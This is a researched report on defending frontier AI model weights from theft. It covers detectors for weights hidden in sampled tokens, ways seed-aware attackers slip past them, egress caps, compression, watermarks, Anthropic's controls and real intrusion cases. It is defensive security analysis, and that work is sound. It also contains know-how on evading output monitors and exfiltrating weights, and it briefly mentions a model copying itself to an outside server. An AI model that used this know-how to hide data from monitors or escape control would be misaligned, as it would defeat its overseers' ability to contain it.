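The attacker and the accomplice first agree on a code. The attacker then receives a seed and a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and writes an answer. If the warden flags the answer, the attacker loses. Otherwise the accomplice tries to reconstruct the string, and the attacker wins only if every bit is right. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and keeps the attacker's chance of winning close to 1 in 2ⁿ, the chance of guessing the string at random.

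To avoid a flag, the attacker must send only tokens that the warden accepts. If the warden accepts k tokens at some position, the choice between them carries at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. The sum over all positions limits the total leak, whatever encoding the attacker uses. Because the limit applies to each token, the attacker can't escape it by pausing or using more accounts.

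The researchers estimated this limit for two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They labeled a token "safe" if numerical noise could plausibly explain it. They labeled other tokens "suspicious" if they were among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" if they were not. Each suspicious token can carry only a few bits because there are only a few to choose from.

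On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, an attacker could leak less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. In the researchers' example, stealing a one-terabyte model through traffic of one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as under 10⁻², or 1%, in their abstract, but as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, in their list of contributions. The smaller figure is very probably right, because their charts plot the rate in percent and the abstract seems to have omitted the percent sign. The rate is the share of honest tokens that the check labels dangerous, so even 0.01% produces many flags on a busy service.

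The 200-fold slowdown somewhat overstates the check's benefit because it is relative to a theoretical maximum of about 16 bits per token, which an attacker could reach only by sending gibberish that a perplexity filter would catch. The check limits leaks to half a percent of that maximum, or 0.08 bits per token, which is only about 12 times slower than hiding one bit per token in natural text. However, this limit assumes that the attacker exploits every acceptable token perfectly and has an accomplice who knows the model's probabilities, so real leaks would probably be slower. The measurements used ordinary prompts, so it is unknown whether attackers could find prompts that produce unusually many near ties.

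The limit is tighter if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions allowed more than one token. If each of those allowed two, and the attacker had little time to search for favourable answers, 100 tokens could carry about two bits. Rinberg and colleagues prove a bound of this kind under a model they call very simplified.

### Adding up evidence across answers

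A limit slows a theft but doesn't necessarily reveal it. To catch an attacker who leaks a little in each answer, the defender has to combine evidence from many answers. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately did not specify how to do this, because the best way depends on whether the attacker uses one customer's answers, one chip's output or the first token of many answers.

In October 2026 Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed using an e-process to check a model server's outputs for leaked weights. The method needs an event that is rare on an honest server. Mismatches with the expected tokens are too common on their own, since 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The detector therefore also uses the expected token's lead over its nearest rival. Roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched where this lead was smallest, compared with fewer than 0.1%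 where it was largest. The detector tracks seven events, each of which requires a mismatch with a lead of at least a certain size.

After every answer, the detector updates the evidence for each event with the earlier betting rule, 1 + λ(A − q), but replaces q with q⁺, a cautious upper estimate of how often the event happens on an honest server. It limits each bet so that one answer can't cut the evidence by more than half. It averages the evidence from the seven events and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

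If q⁺ is 10% for one of the events and every answer from a compromised server triggers that event, the first answer multiplies the evidence by 5 and each later one by 5.5. This event alone would set off the alarm at the fifth answer, even after averaging with six other events that contributed nothing.

The guarantee is that, on an honest server,

P(the average ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α + γ.

The researchers set both α and γ to 0.5%. Here α is the chance that the evidence reaches 200 by luck, and γ is the chance that at least one q⁺ is too low. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is thus at most 1%, however long the detector runs.

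### Results against two attackers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calibrated the detector on 250 honest answers from each of four models and tested it on answers to 250 other prompts. They drew repeatedly from these test answers to make 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each setting.

The researchers tested two attackers. A "seed-blind" attacker knows the model's probabilities but not the seed, so it can't tell which token the trusted machine expects. Some of its mismatches therefore occur where the expected token has a wide lead. A "seed-aware" attacker can reconstruct the expected token and deviate only in near ties, where honest servers also produce mismatches, but this leaves it fewer places to hide data. They tested the seed-aware attacker at three rates, all below 0.05 bits per token.

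| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Seed-blind attacker: median answers before alarm | Seed-aware attacker caught, low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The detector caught the seed-blind attacker in every stream and raised no false alarms. The 1,000 streams reuse the same 250 answers, so they are not independent trials. Still, when the honest answers ran in their original order, the evidence never rose above about 1.2, far below the threshold of 200.

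Against the seed-aware attacker, the detector did well on the two models with little numerical noise but almost never worked on the two noisier ones. Both noisier models are mixtures of experts, in which a small rounding difference can send a piece of text to a different part of the model. The researchers caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

The small calibration set may also have made the detector less sensitive. The researchers estimated each q⁺ from only 125 honest answers. By their formula, even an event that never occurred in those answers gets a q⁺ of about 5.6%, and a leak that triggers the event less often than that builds up no evidence in the long run. If the event never occurred in 12,500 honest answers, its q⁺ would be about 0.06%. A company with millions of answers could therefore build a more sensitive detector, although more data would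 not help where honest mismatches really are common.

### Why an alarm on single tokens failed

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied the labels of Rinberg and colleagues to the same streams and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule never caught the seed-blind attacker, and it gave a false alarm on every one of the honest streams.

The seed-blind attacker always chose from the model's top few tokens, so the rule labelled its mismatches suspicious at worst. But an honest server sometimes draws an unlikely token by chance. If rounding changes the outcome at such a position, the token can be both implausible under the seed and low in the model's ranking, and the rule then labels it dangerous.

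The number of tokens also explains the false alarms. The 250 honest test answers contained between about 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, depending on the model. A false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce an average of 5 to 11 false flags over that many tokens. Because a single flag triggers the alarm, a false alarm is almost certain within a few hundred answers.

Rinberg and colleagues designed the labels to limit how much an attacker can leak, and that limit applies even when no alarm goes off. They never proposed raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. A rule that counted suspicious tokens might have caught the seed-blind attacker, who produced many of them, but the comparison didn't include such a rule.

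### Keeping the seed secret

The defender can make practical use of the difference between the two attackers by keeping the seed away from the server that an intruder might control. A separate, protected machine could choose the tokens, or it could release the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one. Rinberg and colleagues expect the extra computation to be small compared with that of running the model, though the system would need careful engineering.

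They also recommend that companies not let customers set the seed or see token probabilities. In both attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, the accomplice needed those probabilities to recover the data. Withholding the probabilities, as some companies' interfaces do, would stop these attacks, but an attacker could still use a slower code that works from the text alone.

### What the guarantee assumes

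The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the server was clean during calibration and the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same afterwards. If any of these changes, the company needs another trusted period to recalibrate, because an intruder already present could poison the new baseline.

The test servers also varied less in their responses to identical requests than a commercial service does, because they handled one request at a time. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and found that about 5% of the points in the text had more than one continuation. For a Llama model on their own equipment, only 0.2% did. More variation gives a seed-aware attacker more room to hide data, so detection may be harder on a busy service than these experiments suggest.

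The trusted machine and the log must also be out of the intruder's reach. An intruder who can send answers without logging them, or predict which ones the machine will check, can avoid the check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the machine almost completely from the network, which is possible because it doesn't have to keep pace with customer requests. They also suggest blocking any message from leaving the data centre unless it answers a recorded request.

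The main gap in the evidence about patient intruders is that every answer in the attack streams came from a compromised server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues didn't test an intruder who uses one server among many, or who hides data in only a small share of a server's answers. Mixing in honest answers makes each event less frequent, so the evidence would build up more slowly or not at all. A defender could keep separate evidence for each server, which would at least stop honest servers from diluting the signal.

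### Small secrets

A 200-fold slowdown can stretch the theft of a large file from days to months or years. It does much less to protect a password, a customer's private prompt or an encryption key. A typical key has 256 bits, while a terabyte has eight trillion, about 30 billion times as many. An intruder may therefore be able to send out a key before the detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge.

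A small secret can also be enough to steal a model. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly protected storage system and then needs only the decryption key. Checking the model server's outputs can't reliably stop the thief from getting the key, so the company has to protect its backups and the systems that hold its keys as carefully as the server.

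## Estimates of the time that limits on outgoing data buy

A cap on the total data that leaves a data centre sets a minimum time for sending out a large file, even if a thief controls every server behind the cap. It doesn't distinguish a thief's data from a customer's, but it works without the trusted machine, complete log and clean calibration period needed to check a model server's answers.

### Large weights and small answers

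In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed protecting model weights by limiting outgoing data. A frontier model's weights are enormous compared with emails or source code, while its customers mostly receive short pieces of text. If all the answers a model ever sends take up less space than its weights, the company can cap total outgoing data at the size of those answers. Even a thief who has taken over all the servers then can't send all the weights out over the network during the model's working life.

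Greenblatt had an economic reason to expect the volume of answers to stay fairly small. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers then used the model to process thousands of times as much text as it was trained on, the company would have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected a company's best model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training. Customers send in most of those tokens, and these don't count towards the cap.

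That alone doesn't bring the answers below the size of the weights, as one of Greenblatt's examples shows. Suppose GPT-6 has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for everyone on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in all. At two bytes per token, the books take up 1,600 terabytes, sixteen times as much as the weights. Greenblatt hoped to compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, or 10 terabytes in all. In an experiment with small models, Greenblatt's collaborator Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, the level at which the books and the weights are the same size, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

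Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that serious work on compression and upload limits would at least provide a useful line of defence. Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers, OpenAI in particular, had moved towards smaller models that do more computing per answer. But a company doesn't have to send customers the model's intermediate reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer, so the shift weakens the idea less than it might seem to.

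### A terabyte of weights against a terabyte a day

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, turned the idea into an estimate of time. They assumed that a frontier model takes up about 1 terabyte and that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day. With a cap that just fits this traffic,

shortest time for a theft = size of the weights / daily cap = about one day.

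The traffic figure is a guess and contains an arithmetic error. The calculation starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. It assumes that each token takes up two bytes, that half of the tokens are output, and that OpenAI produces four times as much. A trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes stated, so these assumptions give 4 terabytes a day, and the estimate of one day falls to six hours. A reader of the post guessed that only about a tenth of tokens are output, which would lower the total to 0.8 terabytes a day.

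One day is also the worst case, in which the thief uses the whole connection and customers get nothing. Another reader asked whether people would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The reply agreed that they would and suggested scaling the estimate, so a thief who could use only a tenth of the traffic would need ten days. The worst case is still useful because it is easy to verify. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues expect the limit to be enforced by fewer than 200 lines of code, or simply by the capacity of a wire.

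The cap has to leave room for busy periods. If customers use 1 terabyte a day and the cap is 1.5, a thief can take half a terabyte a day without delaying anyone, and so copy the whole file in two days. But this raises outgoing traffic by half, which a rate-based alarm should detect quickly on a service with steady demand. A thief who takes less each day is harder to detect but needs more time. The cap therefore prevents only the fastest thefts, and the alarm has to detect the slower ones.

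### Compressing the answers

A company can lower the cap without turning customers away if it compresses answers before they leave the protected servers and restores them outside. Language models compress text well because they predict it well. In tests on real chatbot conversations, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used a general-purpose model to shrink the text to 18% of its original size, and small add-ons trained on particular topics reduced it to 9%. When the system had to choose the add-on from the customer's question alone, the text still shrank to 10%. In their example, general-purpose compression extends the time needed to exfiltrate the model from one day to about five, and the add-ons extend it to about ten.

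These methods restore every word. The researchers also asked the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, which cut solutions to maths and coding problems to about 3% of their original size. They put the resulting time at 20 days, which is cautious because the 3% figure alone would give 33 days. However, customers no longer get the model's original text, which may matter more to people who want an essay than to people who want the answer to a sum.

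Their most extreme method resembles the game of Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected servers attempts the problem, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and then revises it. Only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the servers, because the large model can predict the questions. The method closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. It failed when the small model checked every step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, or when its questions were too confused to be useful.

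When the method works, it shrinks the text to between 0.06% and 0.4% of its original size. At 0.4%, the theft would take 250 days, but only if the method worked every time. If it worked for half of the traffic and the rest went out at 10% of its original size, the average would be 5.2% and the theft would take 19 days. The failures would use up nearly all of the allowance, so making the method more reliable would add much more time than making it compress further. The large model would also have to detect when the small one had failed. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues don't consider the method ready for use.

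### Larger models and much more traffic

Both round numbers look low for 2026. According to a reader's comment on the same post, OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. If a tenth of those tokens were output, the API sent out 1.7 terabytes a day. The same reader estimated that Google sent out about 7 terabytes a day in July 2025, or 0.7 terabytes from each data centre if it had ten. Google's total had doubled in two months, and the reader noted that eight more months at that rate would multiply it by 16.

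Models have grown too. Elon Musk has put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at three trillion parameters and Grok 5 at six trillion. Three trillion parameters take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes, depending on the number format. The reader settled on 1 to 10 terabytes for a model and 1 to 10 terabytes of text per data centre per day, and the post's author largely agreed.

With these ranges, a cap gives defenders between 2.4 hours and ten days without compression, and between one and 100 days with tenfold compression. The weights in Greenblatt's GPT-6 example were at least ten times as large as any in this range, so the later doubt about smaller models was justified. If traffic keeps growing faster than models, a cap will give defenders less time each year.

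### Shrinking the stolen file

A thief can also compress the model. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but a thief can go further because a stolen model only has to work well after more training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which they call a 16-fold reduction, though these figures give about 14-fold. After brief retraining, the model scored 54.9% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original.

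The result is less certain for larger models. With less retraining, the score of a model with seven billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when its size was reduced about 11-fold, and by five points when it was reduced fivefold. Brown and colleagues suspect that very large models can be compressed with less damage, because the numerical errors in a 70-billion-parameter model's weights stayed small at a 160-fold reduction. They didn't test whether that model could still answer questions.

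The table applies a 14-fold reduction to the example of 1 terabyte of weights and 1 terabyte of text a day. The times are for a thief who has the whole connection.

| How the answers leave | Daily cap | Full file | File shrunk 14-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.7 hours |
| General-purpose compression | 0.2 TB | 5 days | 9 hours |
| Compression with topic add-ons | 0.1 TB | 10 days | 17 hours |
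| Brief rewriting | 0.05 TB | 20 days | 1.4 days |
| Yes-or-no questions, if they always worked | 0.004 TB | 250 days | 18 days |

The thief's compression roughly cancels the best the defender can do now. The last column probably understates how long the theft would take at many companies, though, because they already store their models in compact formats. If the 1-terabyte file uses four bits per parameter, compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks it only about 3.5-fold, which cuts the ten days to about three.

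### Theft through the thief's own accounts

Brown and colleagues calculated much longer times because they assume the thief can only hide data in answers to fake accounts. Their imagined service sends about 3 terabytes of text a day and protects a 3.6-terabyte model, so a thief who could use the whole connection would need little more than a day. Stealing the model through fake accounts would take about 6,000 days, or sixteen years, even at the upper end of their assumptions about the thief's capacity. The checks that force the thief to hide the data therefore make the theft take several thousand times longer than it would under the cap alone.

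Shrinking the file 32-fold would reduce the sixteen years to about six months. That much compression is extreme, since the small model's exam score had already dropped to 48.4% at 28-fold.

How long the theft takes depends as much on the kind of output as on the file size. If each user also receives one image a day, it takes about four months with the full file and four days with the shrunken one. Adding half an hour of audio a day cuts this to six days for the full file and under five hours for the shrunken one. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, and limiting the data that passes between them, so that the limit protecting the language model's weights only has to allow for text.

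They convert time into risk with their fixed daily chance of discovery, which they set at 0.1%. A theft lasting T days succeeds with probability

(1 − 0.001)^T.

The sixteen-year theft succeeds about 0.2% of the time and the six-month theft about 83% of the time. Brown and colleagues call the daily chance of detection highly situational and acknowledge that it doesn't rise when the thief is more active. A smaller file also lets a thief leak data more slowly, but their formula doesn't lower the chance of detection for slower leaks, so compression probably weakens rate-based alarms more than these percentages suggest.

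### Changing or marking the weights

The same researchers tested ways to alter the weights so that stealing them is harder or less useful. Training a model to resist compression raised the cost of compressing it by only 3% to 10%.

Another defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen before and after a change don't fit together. If this worked, a thief would have to take the whole file between two changes, at a rate that a cap could prevent or an alarm could catch. But Brown and colleagues found that a thief can undo the changes. They recovered a usable version of one layer with few resources, although recovering a whole model at once seemed much harder.

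They had more success with a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. It takes about a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and they could still read it without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens. A watermark doesn't slow a theft, but if a stolen copy turns up, the company can use it to learn which data centre to search and which period of its logs to examine. This is especially useful after a slow theft that raised no alarm.

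The researchers didn't test the watermark against a thief who tries to remove it. In their compression experiment, restoring the small model took a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as many as the watermark test used, so it isn't clear that the watermark would survive the kind of theft they warn about.

### What Anthropic has put in place

The AI developer Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The controls are part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which sets stronger protections for more capable models. They limit the rate of outgoing data, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks unusual. The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how many days it would delay a theft. Anthropic wrote that it expected to reach limits low enough to make stealing the weights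 before detection very difficult, which implies that it had not reached them yet.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the bandwidth limit more experimental than the other new measures. The limit had already brought one benefit, because the company first had to find out how data were leaving its systems. Anthropic also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

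The standard aims to stop criminals, corporate spies and insiders who can't access the systems that process weights. It doesn't aim to stop insiders who can, state attackers, or the most patient thieves, the "advanced persistent threats" that stay in a network for a long time. The thief in Brown and colleagues' calculations is an advanced persistent threat.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) keeps the same exclusions. It describes the limits as making theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", which is a more modest aim than preventing it. The report rates the protections on the weights as a weak mitigating factor against a model copying itself to an outside server, and Anthropic's monitoring of internal use as a moderate one.

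The bandwidth limits were still in place in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report. In that report, Anthropic lists ten controls on the weights and withholds caveats about six of them, without identifying which six, so the bandwidth limits may have weaknesses that the public version leaves out. Anthropic also stated that no frontier developer could yet stop the most capable state attackers. It expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as companies close off other routes, including distillation. Better defences against extraction may therefore lead some adversaries to try to steal the weights instead.

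At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Blocking by default complements a cap, because limiting the servers that answer customers is of little use if data can leave without limit through a forgotten connection elsewhere. It also leaves the company fewer connections to measure.

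A company can set a far lower limit on systems that don't serve customers. RAND's example for sealed research environments is 1% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, a thief would need a century to exfiltrate the full file, or about seven years if it were compressed 14-fold.

### Where caps fail

Caps protect small models poorly, because these models have smaller files and often write more text than a company's larger ones. Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 100 gigabytes, which could leave in 2.4 hours under a cap of 1 terabyte a day. Compressing the model's answers tenfold would allow a cap a tenth as large, extending the time to a day. A thief might also try to distil a large model into a smaller one inside the data centre and steal that. Greenblatt thought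 this would be hard to hide, since it would occupy many processors for a long time.

Many organisations adapt a public model with a small set of private weights, typically 10 to 200 megabytes, and these are the only part worth stealing. Rinberg, Carrell and co-authors estimated from the habits of about 20 colleagues that a team of that size receives roughly 0.7 gigabytes of answers a day. If the limit were rounded up to 1 gigabyte a day, a 100-megabyte set of weights could leave in 2.4 hours. Current compression methods would extend this to between half a day and two days. No workable limit makes any difference for an encryption key or a password.

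A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop somebody from carrying a storage drive out of the building, so insider theft needs other defences. The people with physical access may not even work for the developer. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google, whose data centres Anthropic uses, could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. An Anthropic employee disagreed and believed the company was highly protected even against partners' staff who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. Greenblatt would consider it a big win if thieves had to use physical methods, because breaking into a data centre is riskier than working from another country.

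A thief who can't remove the model may still be able to use it on the company's own servers. Greenblatt considered such secret use much less harmful than losing the weights, but still a serious problem. A cap on outgoing data sized for millions of customers would hardly restrict it, so the company would have to look for unexplained use of its processors instead.

Finally, a separate cap at each site protects less than it seems to. If ten data centres hold the same 1-terabyte model and each may send out 1 terabyte a day, a thief inside all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in 2.4 hours. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. To calculate how long its limits would delay a thief, a company has to divide the file size by the combined allowance of every site a single intruder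 could reach. That allowance rises with each new data centre, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds capacity at providers whose security varies.

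## Case reports of long intrusions and insider theft

The times in these estimates are calculated. Cases of real spies and dishonest employees give a better idea of how long a patient thief can last and what exposes one. None of the cases below is a theft of a frontier model's weights, but several involve technology companies' code, email or designs. The important facts in each case are how long the theft lasted, how much the thief took, what exposed it, and whether an alarm on unusual rates played any part.

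### A year on machines that security software doesn't cover

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting access to a machine. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in break-ins at American law firms, software providers and other technology companies. The investigators, from Google and its security firm Mandiant, suspect that the intruders have links to China. The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. In many cases they went unnoticed for longer than the victim kept its logs, so nobody could establish how they had got in.

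The intruders were most interested in the email of particular people, such as developers, system administrators and staff who worked on matters of interest to the Chinese government. In several cases they also logged in to a company's internal code repository with valid passwords and downloaded whole projects. Yoder and colleagues do not report how much data the intruders took.

The intruders put the backdoor on appliances, such as the systems that manage a company's virtual machines. Most appliances can't run ordinary security software, and many companies leave them out of their central logs. In at least two cases the intruders copied an important server and left the copy switched off, so they could read its files without its security software running. A detector that receives no data from a machine will miss a theft there, whatever its threshold and however far back it looks.

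Yoder and colleagues mention no case in which an alarm on traffic volume exposed the intruders. Several companies found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for code typical of it. Sometimes the intruders had already removed it from the live systems, and only the backups showed that it had been there.

Yoder and colleagues advise other companies to look for events that rarely happen in normal operation. An appliance has little reason to contact the internet except to download updates and send crash reports to its manufacturer. They therefore consider a long-lived connection to any other address very suspicious, even if it carries little data.

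The delay formula shows why this works. Suppose an appliance contacts an unknown address on one normal day in 1,000, and on every day of an intrusion. The relative entropy is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9 a day. With one false alarm every 1,000 days, the formula gives a delay of one day. An intruder who connects less often takes longer to catch, but the first connection is still enough to raise the alarm. The company has to know that the appliance exists, so Yoder and colleagues recommend an inventory as the first step.

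Yoder and colleagues also published a few automatic rules. One is rate-based and counts how many different encrypted DNS services a machine contacts within two hours. They rate its severity as low. None of the rules measures how much data leaves.

After the victim company began investigating, the intruders installed a copy of the backdoor with a built-in timer that kept it from contacting them until a date months away. If the company had watched its traffic closely for a few weeks after cleaning up, it would have seen nothing from this copy and might have treated those weeks as a clean baseline.

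### Three other intrusions by states

Volt Typhoon, a group that broke into the networks of American infrastructure operators, appears to have kept access to some of them for at least five years. It studied each network at length and adapted its methods to it. An intruder whose main aim is to keep access doesn't need to send out much data, so an alarm on the volume of outgoing traffic has little to detect.

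In 2020, spies whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, starting in March. Nobody found the backdoor until December, when the security company FireEye discovered it while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. An early clue was a single odd event that a person decided to question, the registration of a second phone to an employee's account for login checks.

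The break-in at Microsoft by the Russian group Midnight Blizzard is a clear example of an attacker avoiding a rate-based detector. Many login systems lock an account after a set number of wrong passwords. Starting in late November 2023, the group guessed passwords for a limited number of accounts, making few attempts on each and spreading the attempts over many home internet connections. It got into an old test account that had no second login step, and from there into the email of some senior leaders and security staff, where it took some emails and attached documents.

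Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after the guessing began, and traced it through mailbox access records. A lower limit on wrong passwords might have caught the guessing, but it would also have locked out employees who mistyped. A second login step would have made the guessed password useless on its own, even if the guessing went undetected.

### An engineer who copied files for a year

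Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres and was allowed to read confidential documents about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential Google files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files contained trade secrets about the design of Google's AI chips and about the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

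That averages about 20 files a week. Ding first copied the material into another program on his work laptop and converted it to a new format, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers, and the company kept records of uploads to outside storage services. Automated tools and analysts also regularly checked login locations and door-badge scans. Google's records later revealed the year of uploads, but nobody noticed them at the time. Prosecutors described no alarm on the rate of uploads, so it isn't clear whether Google had one that failed or had none.

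Twenty files a week would be hard to spot in a software engineer's total traffic, but much easier to spot in a count of uploads to personal accounts, if most engineers make almost none. Even that count would have had to cover a long period, because Ding uploaded files periodically.

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days, though the indictment does not explain how. Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files or the Chinese startup he had founded.

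Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as the startup's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It only then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first one. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but this is true only of the December upload.

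Google's monitoring caught the smaller theft, but the investigation stopped too early. If the company had searched Ding's whole history after the first alert, it could have found the rest three weeks sooner. The search in late December succeeded only because Google had kept the records. With 90 days of logs, which Mandiant describes as standard, it would have found none of the first year's uploads.

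The size of the theft took longer to establish. The US Department of Justice's original *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500 files, even though the FBI had already searched the account. Eleven months later, the figure was raised to more than 1,000.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

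The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The thief still went unnoticed for a year and a half at one of the world's best-equipped technology companies, and a trained spy in the same job might have gone undetected for longer.

### Two cases at AI developers in 2026

In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, without permission since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, partly from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group still had access when the story came out.

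Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The group involved could use the model but did not have its weights, so there was no large outgoing file to detect. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. If its members otherwise used the model much as permitted users did, their query counts would have looked normal, and Anthropic would have had to check users' identities to detect them.

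The charge in the other case involves no network traffic. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI employee over a hidden listening device, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The engineer allegedly hid the recorder in a room where executives met, and a judge has set the trial for 20 January, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). The charge is unproven. A recorder can't copy weights, but it can pick up research plans or security arrangements without sending anything through the company's network, so egress limits and traffic alarms can't stop or detect it.

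### Dwell times and who discovers a break-in

Individual cases can be unusual, so statistics from many investigations are also useful. Security firms measure dwell time, the time an intruder is in a network before anyone discovers the break-in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so count as insiders.

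In 52% of the investigations, the victim's own organisation found the first evidence of the break-in. In the rest, the victim learned of it from outsiders (34%, down from 43% in 2024) or from the attackers themselves (14%).

The 52% is an upper limit on what alarms of any kind caught, because organisations also find break-ins themselves when an employee notices something odd or staff scan old backups. Rate-based alarms can account for only part of it, and Mandiant's published summary doesn't break the figure down by type of detector.

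### Why the median says little about patient intruders

A median does not reflect how long the longest cases last. Suppose a firm investigates 100 break-ins, of which 84 lasted two weeks and 16 lasted six months. The median is two weeks, and it would still be two weeks if the 16 had lasted six years.

Many of the short cases are also short because the attacker wanted them to be. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and have to announce themselves to demand payment. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. The dwell time in those cases mostly measures how fast the gang worked, rather than how fast the victim could have found an intruder who kept quiet.

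The median rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, while the share of groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. This change in the mix can raise the median even if every kind of attacker is found as quickly as before, so the rise doesn't show that detectors got worse.

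For a company that expects a state to steal its weights, 122 days is a better starting point than 14, and the BRICKSTORM figure of 393 may be better still. But 393 is an average, which a few very long intrusions can raise a great deal. For example, nine intrusions of 100 days and one of 3,030 days would also average 393. The average alone doesn't show whether most BRICKSTORM victims had intruders for about a year or a few had them for much longer.

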